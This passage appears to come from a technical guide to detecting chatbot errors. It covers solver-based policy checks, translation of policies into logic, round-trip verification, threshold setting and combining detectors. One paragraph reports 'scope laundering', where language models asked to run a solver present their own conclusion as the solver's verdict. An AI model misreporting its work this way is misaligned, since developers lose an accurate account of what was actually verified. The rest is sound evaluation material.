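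The main test used translated policies that no person had corrected. In a smaller study of an airline's refund policy, with 62 test items, several hours of human correction raised the share of valid answers that were confirmed from 25.0% to 45.5% and cut wrong confirmations from two to none. Only about a third of the items were kept out of the correction work, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

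### The product's claim and its documented limits

In its August 2025 launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" but doesn't define accuracy. In the later paper's test, accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. Confirming every answer would have scored 67%. The notice may refer to a different test, but a customer who expects the service to recognize 99% of correct answers will probably be disappointed.

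According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a "valid" result covers only the parts of a text that the policy's variables capture. Its example is a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service might return "valid".

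The shop's formula has variables for the item's condition, the number of days and the refund. Suppose the chatbot says that an unopened item returned on day 10 gets a refund and that return postage is free. The solver can prove the first claim, but it can't test the second because the formula has no variable for postage. The service can report that it failed to translate part of a text, and a developer should treat that report as a warning even if the result is "valid". For facts the policy doesn't cover, the program still needs one of the other checks.

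### Translation errors

The solver can only work with the formulas it receives. The shop's rule says that it refunds *only* unopened items, and *only* within 14 days. A model might translate this with a one-way arrow:

refund ⇒ (NOT opened AND days ≤ 14)

That is literally correct, since "only" states what a refund requires and doesn't promise one. The solver would still refute the claims in cases A and B. But it would mark every true promise of a refund as undecided, including one for an unopened item returned on day 10, because nothing in the formula guarantees a refund.

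*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, June 2026) tested such translations on real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a passage from a contract with a statement, and the solver decides whether the passage proves the statement, refutes it or does neither. The solver was right on 74.5% of items when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the translation and on 42–60% with four other models. Always answering "neither" would have scored 48%. The paper's breakdown of Claude's errors adds up to only 12%, not 25.5%, so the 74.5% figure may be too low.

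Some translations never ran. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 23.6% of items still had no usable code after three repair attempts. Others contained rules that weren't in the contract. One passage only required a party to return materials on request, but the translation added permissions and obligations that survive the end of the agreement. The solver will treat an invented rule as part of the policy and may use it to prove a false claim.

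Models can also leave out assumptions that people take for granted. One contract covered all information disclosed, in whatever form. Most readers would conclude that it covers spoken information, but a solver needs a rule stating that speech is a form of disclosure. When Wang and colleagues relabeled an existing dataset by strict logic, 71 items moved from "proved" to "neither" for similar reasons. The same problem would arise if a shop's policy said "unopened" and a customer called a box "still sealed".

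The team also asked the models to run the solver themselves and report its verdict. Depending on the model, 15.3–52.5% of items showed what the paper calls scope laundering, in which a model presents its own conclusion as if it came from the solver. Excluding items with invalid code lowers the highest figure to 28.6%. Claude's reported verdicts were 83.0% accurate, better than the solver's, perhaps because Claude could make up for faults in its own formulas, but a verdict reached that way isn't a proof. A developer can avoid the problem by having ordinary code run the solver and read its output.

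### Chains of exceptions

Policies often have exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, test this with an invented law on spacecraft crews. An applicant needs 500 flight hours and a licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is always exempt (D). In logic:

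requirement met = A OR (B AND NOT C) OR D

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails A and B but satisfies D, so the requirement is met. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got this wrong in all three attempts, apparently because they treated the exemption for experienced pilots as dependent on age.

In March 2026, Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 spacecraft questions correctly. A month later, under the same name and with the same prompt, it answered 67 correctly. Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 62 to 60. The solver got all 68 right both times. Simpson and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a solver-based system, argue that a regulated business can't rely on a test score that changes without notice.

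The solver was bound to get a perfect score because it ran on rules that people had written in advance, and the same rules defined the right answers. The test therefore shows how the solver performs once the translation is correct. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their system guarantees only the execution of the rules. They also report better accuracy than three leading models on 949 cases from LegalBench, an existing legal benchmark. This is stronger evidence because the cases came from outside the company.

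The advantage over the best models has also been shrinking. GPT-5.4 got every spacecraft question right in March. On 20 harder insurance questions in April, four model configurations each got between 18 and 20 right.

Exceptions can also cause errors when a policy is translated into rules. The airline in An and colleagues' study states near the start of its policy that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Much later, it lists exceptions, including passengers denied boarding. The automatic translation turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions. When a chatbot correctly said that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund, the service reported that the stated facts contradicted the policy. It also returned the two conflicting rules, which made the fault easy to find.

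A missed exception goes undetected if leaving it out doesn't create a conflict with another rule. Suppose the shop also refunds opened items that are faulty, but the translation leaves this out. The solver would then reject a true answer that an opened, faulty kettle can be refunded, and give the shop's policy as the reason.

### Translating there and back

Round-trip translation looks for such faults without a correct formula to compare against. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, a paper at the ICML machine learning conference, describe the steps:

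1. A language model translates a rule into a formula.
2. It translates the formula back into ordinary language, without seeing the original rule.
3. It translates that new text into a second formula.
4. A solver tests whether the two formulas can ever differ. If they can, at least one step changed the meaning.

For example, "within 14 days" might become days ≤ 14 in the first formula and days < 14 in the second. The solver would report that they differ on day 14.

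When the formulas differ, a model looks for the first step that went wrong, and the program repairs that step and repeats the later ones. The team tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. The table shows how often the two formulas matched.

| Translating model | Rules | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Traffic | 44.7% | 85.3% |
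| GPT-5.2 | Traffic | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Wildlife | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Wildlife | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 identified the first step as the source of the error in most cases, so nearly every repair meant starting again. When Claude located the errors and GPT-5.2 still did the translating, the matches rose to 90.7% for traffic rules and 94.7% for wildlife rules. No method could repair 26 of the rules, and exceptions were one of the four recurring reasons. The model tended to restate an exception as a positive rule when translating it back into ordinary language, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning.

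Matching formulas are fairly weak evidence of a good translation. The team used an entailment model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. After repair, the model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory 1.4–2.5 times as often when their formulas still differed as when they matched. Even among rules with matching formulas, it classified about 16% this way. The model makes mistakes on legal text, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

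The method can't detect an error that survives the whole trip. Suppose the first translation of the shop's policy drops the condition that items must be unopened:

refund ⇔ (days ≤ 14)

The back-translation would be "The shop refunds items returned within 14 days", and the second formula would match the first. Both formulas would contain the same error, just as the summary and the full answer do in case B. With the policy translated this way, the solver would prove the false claim in case A. Amrollahi and colleagues give a dropped condition as an example of an error the method misses. Comparing the back-translation with the original policy could catch it, and a person can do that in a minute for a policy as short as the shop's.

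### Comparing repeated translations

A developer can also have a model translate the same text into formulas several times and use the solver to group the equivalent ones. This is semantic entropy with a more exact test of whether two outputs mean the same thing. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* to train a small model on a larger model's translations. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, training raised the share of correct first translations from 15.6% to 44.1%.

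Agreement was a weak guide to correctness for this small model. In another of the paper's tests, a translation chosen from the largest group of equivalent ones was correct 25.9% of the time, compared with 24.1% for one chosen at random. One of the two largest groups contained a correct translation in 30.6% of cases. Amazon's requirement that three different models agree had a larger effect, cutting wrong confirmations from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct ones from 317 to 169.

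Disagreement between translations can be useful because it may point to a fault in the policy. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) repeatedly translates 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, using a model with its randomness turned up so that it will produce different readings of an ambiguous sentence. In the shop's case, some translations might count the 14 days from purchase and others from delivery. Better translation wouldn't settle this because the policy doesn't specify the starting date, so the shop would have to rewrite it.

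Formal proof can also show that a checker matches its specification. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns a written policy into a precise specification, then writes both the checker and the proof. The program Lean can verify the proof. The proof doesn't cover the translation from policy to specification, so someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it matches the policy's meaning.

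Test cases are an easy way to do part of that work. For the shop, four returns would expose most of the faults described here: an unopened item on day 14, an unopened item on day 15, an opened item on day 10, and a faulty opened item on day 10. A person who knows the policy writes down the right verdict for each, and the program reruns all four whenever the policy or its translation changes.

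## Setting thresholds, combining checks and measuring how well they detect errors

Most checks other than coded rules return a score, so a developer has to choose a threshold.

### From a score to a decision

1. **Label.** People mark a sample of the chatbot's real answers as true or false.
2. **Score.** The program runs the check on every labelled answer.
3. **Count.** For each possible threshold, it calculates the detection rate and the false alarm rate.
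4. **Choose.** The developer picks the threshold with the most useful pair of rates.
5. **Confirm.** The program measures both rates again on labelled answers that played no part in the choice.

In step 4, the developer can fix either the detection rate or the false alarm rate. Sinha's conformal method fixes the detection rate and lets the false alarm rate vary. If staff can review only a limited number of answers, it makes more sense to fix the false alarm rate. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared detection methods at fixed false alarm rates from 1% to 15%. Raising the rate from 5% to 15% caught many more hallucinations on three of the seven datasets but hardly any more on two others, where reviewers would have had more false alarms to check with almost no benefit.

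Costs can also determine the threshold. Suppose a review costs £2 and a false answer that reaches a customer costs £50. A review is then worthwhile if the chance that the answer is false is above 2/50, or 4%. This rule needs a score that works as a probability, and many scores don't. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared the hallucination rates predicted by six methods with the actual rates. The average gap ranged from 0.185 for an entailment model to 0.466 for a language model judge. With gaps that large, the developer has to use the labelled answers to measure how often answers with a given score are false.

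The labelled answers used to tune a threshold must resemble the answers that will be checked. Cherif tuned thresholds on one of three kinds of question and applied them to the other two. These thresholds always did worse than ones tuned on the same kind of question they were applied to. On real Google queries, for example, the F1 score fell from 0.71 to 0.58 or 0.62, depending on which other kind was used for tuning. There were only eight questions of each kind, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but Chandler and colleagues found a similar problem with entailment checkers.

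Changing the model can also change how well a check detects errors. One of the scores that Pawar and colleagues tested measures how similar repeated answers are. On summaries of financial texts, its AUROC was 0.468 when GPT-4.1-mini wrote them and 0.750 when GPT-5.4 did. Increasing the randomness of sampling raised another method's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.71 on one set of questions but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.46 on another. A developer who changes the model or its settings should therefore label new answers and set the threshold again.

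Measuring a detection rate takes many labelled answers. If 5% of answers are false, 1,000 labelled answers include only 50 false ones. A measured detection rate of 67% then has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with less than 2 points for a false alarm rate of 7%.

### When false answers are rare

The share of flags that are correct, which researchers call precision, depends on how common false answers are:

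precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of answers that are false, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them false. In Sinha's test on HaluEval, the GPT-4o-mini judge detected 67% of false answers and wrongly flagged 7% of true ones. At those rates, it would flag on average 33.5 false answers and 66.5 true ones, so about a third of its 100 flags would be correct. Among the 900 answers it passed, 1.8% would be false, down from 5% before the check.

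With the 78% false alarm rate that Sinha estimated for the embedding method, the check would raise about 775 flags, and only about 4% would be correct. Flagging answers at random would do slightly better, with 5% of flags correct. Sinha's similarity scores had AUROCs well above chance, so the 78% may be too high. These rates all come from one benchmark, and a shop's chatbot would have its own rates.

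The next table keeps the judge's rates and changes only how common false answers are.

| Share of answers that are false | Correct flags per 1,000 answers | False alarms per 1,000 answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 335 | 35 | 91% |
| 20% | 134 | 56 | 71% |
| 5% | 34 | 67 | 34% |
| 1% | 7 | 69 | 9% |

In many benchmarks, including *LongNovel*, about half of the items are bad, so precision measured there will be far higher than it would be in use. When 5% of answers are false, the detection rate must be 19 times the false alarm rate for half of the flags to be correct. A check that detects 67% of false answers would therefore need a false alarm rate of about 3.5%.

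Low precision may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second check. It is a bigger problem if the chatbot withholds every flagged answer, because 67 customers would lose a correct answer to protect 34 from a false one.

### Labels that flatter a detector

Measuring these rates requires knowing which answers are false. People rarely judge every answer in a large test, so many researchers use a program that compares each answer with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) found that one common program of this kind had inflated results. With labels closer to human judgment, the scores of some detection methods dropped by up to 45.9%.

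The program uses ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. If L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, and m and n are their word counts, the score is:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Researchers often label an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. Suppose the reference answer for the shop's time limit is "14 days". The 18-word full answer in case A is true and contains both words of the reference, but it scores 2 × 2 / (18 + 2) = 0.20, so the program would label it a hallucination. The false answer "30 days" scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.50, so the program would label it correct.

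In *The Illusion of Progress*, three people judged 200 answers. They agreed with 40% of the hallucination labels assigned by ROUGE-L and 74% of those assigned by GPT-4o-mini. Both figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary answers, because the sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed.

The researchers then scored existing detection methods against both kinds of label. Perplexity measures how improbable a model's words were according to the probabilities it assigned to them, and EigenScore measures how much the model's internal activations vary across repeated answers. The table shows average AUROCs over three sets of questions.

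| Method | Mistral-7B, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral-7B, judge labels | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L labels | Llama-3.1-8B, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |

Much of the inflation was in the results for Mistral, while some scores for Llama rose slightly with the better labels. The 45.9% drop is for perplexity on one set of questions, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper divides the difference by the lower score, but relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

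Answer length explains part of the inflation. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right, so a detector that responded to length would seem to find hallucinations. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised AUROC with ROUGE-L labels from 0.852 to 0.964 on one set of questions, without changing the facts.

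Length can also be a real sign of error, because wrong answers tended to be longer. With judge labels, the average length of several answers to the same question had an AUROC of 0.71–0.72, close to semantic entropy's 0.73–0.77. A simple word count is therefore a useful baseline for testing new detectors.

Labelling errors can also make a detector look worse than it is. If they are unrelated to the detector's score, they pull AUROC toward 0.5:

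measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − α − β)

Here α is the share of answers labelled false that are really true, and β is the share labelled true that are really false. If both are 10%, an actual AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.82.

This effect is stronger when false answers are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are false, and the labelling program wrongly marks 2% of the true answers as false. That adds 19 true answers to the 50 false ones, so α is 19/69, or about 28%. A check that catches 67% of false answers would then seem to catch only about 50%.

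A detector looks more accurate than it is when the same factor influences both its scores and the labels, as length did with ROUGE-L. This could also happen if one language model labels the answers and a related model checks them, because the two may accept the same false claims. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested six groups of automatic measures on the output of 37 language models and found that they often disagreed with human judgment. A developer who uses automatic labels should have people review a sample of the answers, including some that the detector passed.

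### Detectors that see only the text

A developer who uses a model through an API may see only the text it generates. Three studies from 2026 show how well a detector can find errors using that text alone.

The largest study, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including question answering, summarization, mathematics, code and software tool use. In the main tests, four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote the answers, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them. The text-only detectors were the model's own stated confidence, a measure of word overlap between repeated answers, and two versions of SelfCheckGPT. Other detectors used word probabilities or internal activations. The table shows the average AUROCs for each group and for the best single detector.

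| Model | Text only | Word probabilities | Internal activations | Best single detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The best single detector was always a classifier trained on the model's activations, using labelled answers from the same dataset. Several other detectors that used activations did no better than the text-only ones.

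Text-only detectors did particularly badly on summaries of news articles, with an average AUROC of 0.55–0.61. Three of the four compared repeated summaries with each other and ignored the article, so these results provide little evidence about checking a summary against its source. The weakest results may also be too high, because none of the benchmark's AUROCs is below 0.50, which suggests that any score that pointed the wrong way was reversed. A developer would need labelled answers to know which scores to reverse.

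Li and colleagues also timed the detectors on up to 100 answers from each of four datasets. The text-only methods that needed five extra answers per question took 435–444 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating those answers, and had average AUROCs of 0.77–0.79. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds and reached 0.77. If an API provides word probabilities, it makes sense to try them before generating repeated answers.

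Pawar and colleagues tested larger models: Llama 3.3 70B and three GPT models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4. Their seven datasets had 30 to 200 labelled examples each and ranged from ambiguous questions to handwritten cheques. On GPT-5.4's answers, semantic entropy, which needed only the text, had an AUROC of 0.48–0.62, while a score based on word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.56–0.81. Classifiers trained on both kinds of signal came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset. On every dataset, however, the best method's uncertainty range overlapped with at least one other method's.

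HalluScan, the smallest of the three, tested six methods on four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. An entailment model that compared claims with the context supplied for the question had an average AUROC of 0.88. A method that retrieved evidence from outside sources scored 0.66. Methods without such evidence scored lower, with 0.57 for the model's rating of its own answer, 0.56 for agreement between two answers, and 0.45 for semantic entropy. A language model judge scored 0.55.

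These scores are very uncertain because each combination of model and question type had only eight answers, which make at most 16 pairs of a good and a bad answer. The entailment model reached an AUROC of 1.00 with all four models on one question type, but each of those scores rests on at most 16 comparisons. Semantic entropy also had little chance of distinguishing good answers from bad ones, because two answers either match or differ, so it could take only two values.

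Cherif reports about 18.5 seconds per answer for the entailment method, 18.9 for retrieval and 13.8 for self-rating. The program waited six seconds between requests to stay within the provider's limits, so these times may include some of that waiting. The methods that compared two answers reportedly took less than a millisecond, but that figure seems to exclude the time needed to generate the second answer.

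### What each of RACE's signals adds

If individual signals are weak, a developer can try combining them. Wang and colleagues did this for reasoning models with a method called RACE, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. It adds four scores, each of which is higher when an answer is more suspect:

- **Conflict in the reasoning:** how strongly the main chain of reasoning contradicts the chains from repeated attempts, according to an entailment model
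- **Variation in the answers:** the SINdex score of the repeated answers
- **Poor fit between reasoning and answers:** how uncertain a model is about the words of the repeated answers after it reads the main chain of reasoning
- **Dropped names:** the share of names and other entities that disappear when a model condenses the reasoning

The first score can reveal a problem even when the answers agree. In one example, a model had to name the city where a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters, and its main answer was a hallucination. Three of four answers said New York City, but the reasoning behind them involved different companies, including Smith Barney and Ogilvy.

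The following results are for five reasoning models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. RACE's AUROC was 0.78–0.81.

| Signal | AUROC when used alone | Loss in AUROC when removed from RACE |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the reasoning | 0.75–0.80 | 0.020–0.033 |
| Variation in the answers | 0.75–0.78 | 0.002–0.022 |
| Poor fit between reasoning and answers | 0.67–0.69 | 0.002–0.007 |
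| Dropped names | 0.51–0.57 | 0.001–0.004 |

Of the four signals, the fit between reasoning and answers is the most similar to comparing a full answer with its summary. It is somewhat informative alone, but the other signals seem to provide most of the same information, because removing it lowers the score by less than 0.01. For one model, conflict in the reasoning scored 0.798 alone, and all four signals together scored 0.797.

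RACE gives the four scores equal weight. In four tests, Wang and colleagues also tuned the weights on a fifth of the labelled answers, which raised AUROC on the remaining answers by 0.004–0.045. The best weights differed between models and datasets, so a developer would again need labelled answers that match their own model and data. Generating the extra answers and running RACE took 49% more time than producing one answer.

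### Checks that miss the same errors

Two checks catch more errors than one only if they miss different errors. Suppose each check has a detection rate of 67% and a false alarm rate of 7%, and the program flags an answer if either check reports an error. Gorbett and colleagues' formula for two models that accept the same false claims also gives the share of false answers that both checks miss, where ρ is the correlation between their misses.

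The table applies this to 1,000 answers, 50 of them false, and assumes that the two checks' false alarms are independent.

| Checks | False answers caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 34 | 67 | 34% |
| Two checks, ρ = 0 | 45 | 128 | 26% |
| Two checks, ρ = 0.5 | 39 | 128 | 23% |
| Two checks, ρ = 1 | 34 | 128 | 21% |

In the last row, the second check catches no additional false answers and nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both checks to flag an answer reduces false alarms but misses more false answers. If the checks are fully independent, they jointly flag about 22 false answers and five true ones, so 83% of flags are correct, but more than half of the false answers are missed.

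In practice, different checks can miss many of the same errors. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, all ten sampled answers had the same meaning in 39–99% of the hallucinated cases, depending on the dataset, so semantic entropy was zero. In 21–56% of those cases, the model's word-level uncertainty was also lower than for the median correct answer, so neither signal would give a reason to flag the error. A second model may help if it hasn't learned the same falsehood.

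Embedding similarity, an entailment model and a judge can make different mistakes when they compare a summary with the full answer, so using more than one may help detect disagreements between the two. It won't help detect an error that appears in both.

### An order for the checks

Running the cheapest checks first saves time, because an answer that fails one can go back for revision before the program pays for the others. For the shop's chatbot, the order could be:

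1. **Rules.** Code tests the word limit and the other constraints on form, and checks that every number in the summary appears in the full answer.
2. **Claims.** An entailment model or a judge compares each claim in the summary with the full answer.
3. **Outside evidence.** The program compares the remaining claims with the shop's policy, or a person does.

Case A passes the rules but fails at the second step. Case B passes both and fails only when the program consults the policy. An answer that passes an early check must therefore continue to the next one, because case B would never reach the third step if only doubtful answers were sent there.

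Errors are also rarer among the answers that reach later checks. If the first check has the rates used above, the 900 answers it passes include 16.5 false ones. A second, independent check with the same rates would flag about 73 of these answers, and only 15% of those flags would be correct. The developer should therefore choose the second threshold using labelled answers that passed the first check.

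A program can also predict which check an answer needs. Cherif's router estimates each answer's risk and then runs one method. It sent 45% of answers to the methods that compare two answers, 35% to the entailment model and 20% to retrieval. Compared with using the entailment model on every answer, this cut the average time from 18.5 to 9.4 seconds and lowered AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85, although the paper's abstract gives the loss as 0.1%. Cherif trained the router on the full benchmark's results, so it might do worse on new questions.

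If checking every answer against outside evidence is too expensive, the developer can reserve it for claims that would do the most harm if wrong, such as prices and deadlines. Looking up the refund limit takes one line of code, so the program can do it for every answer that mentions a number of days. Having a person review a random sample of the other answers is also worthwhile, because it shows how many errors the automatic checks miss.
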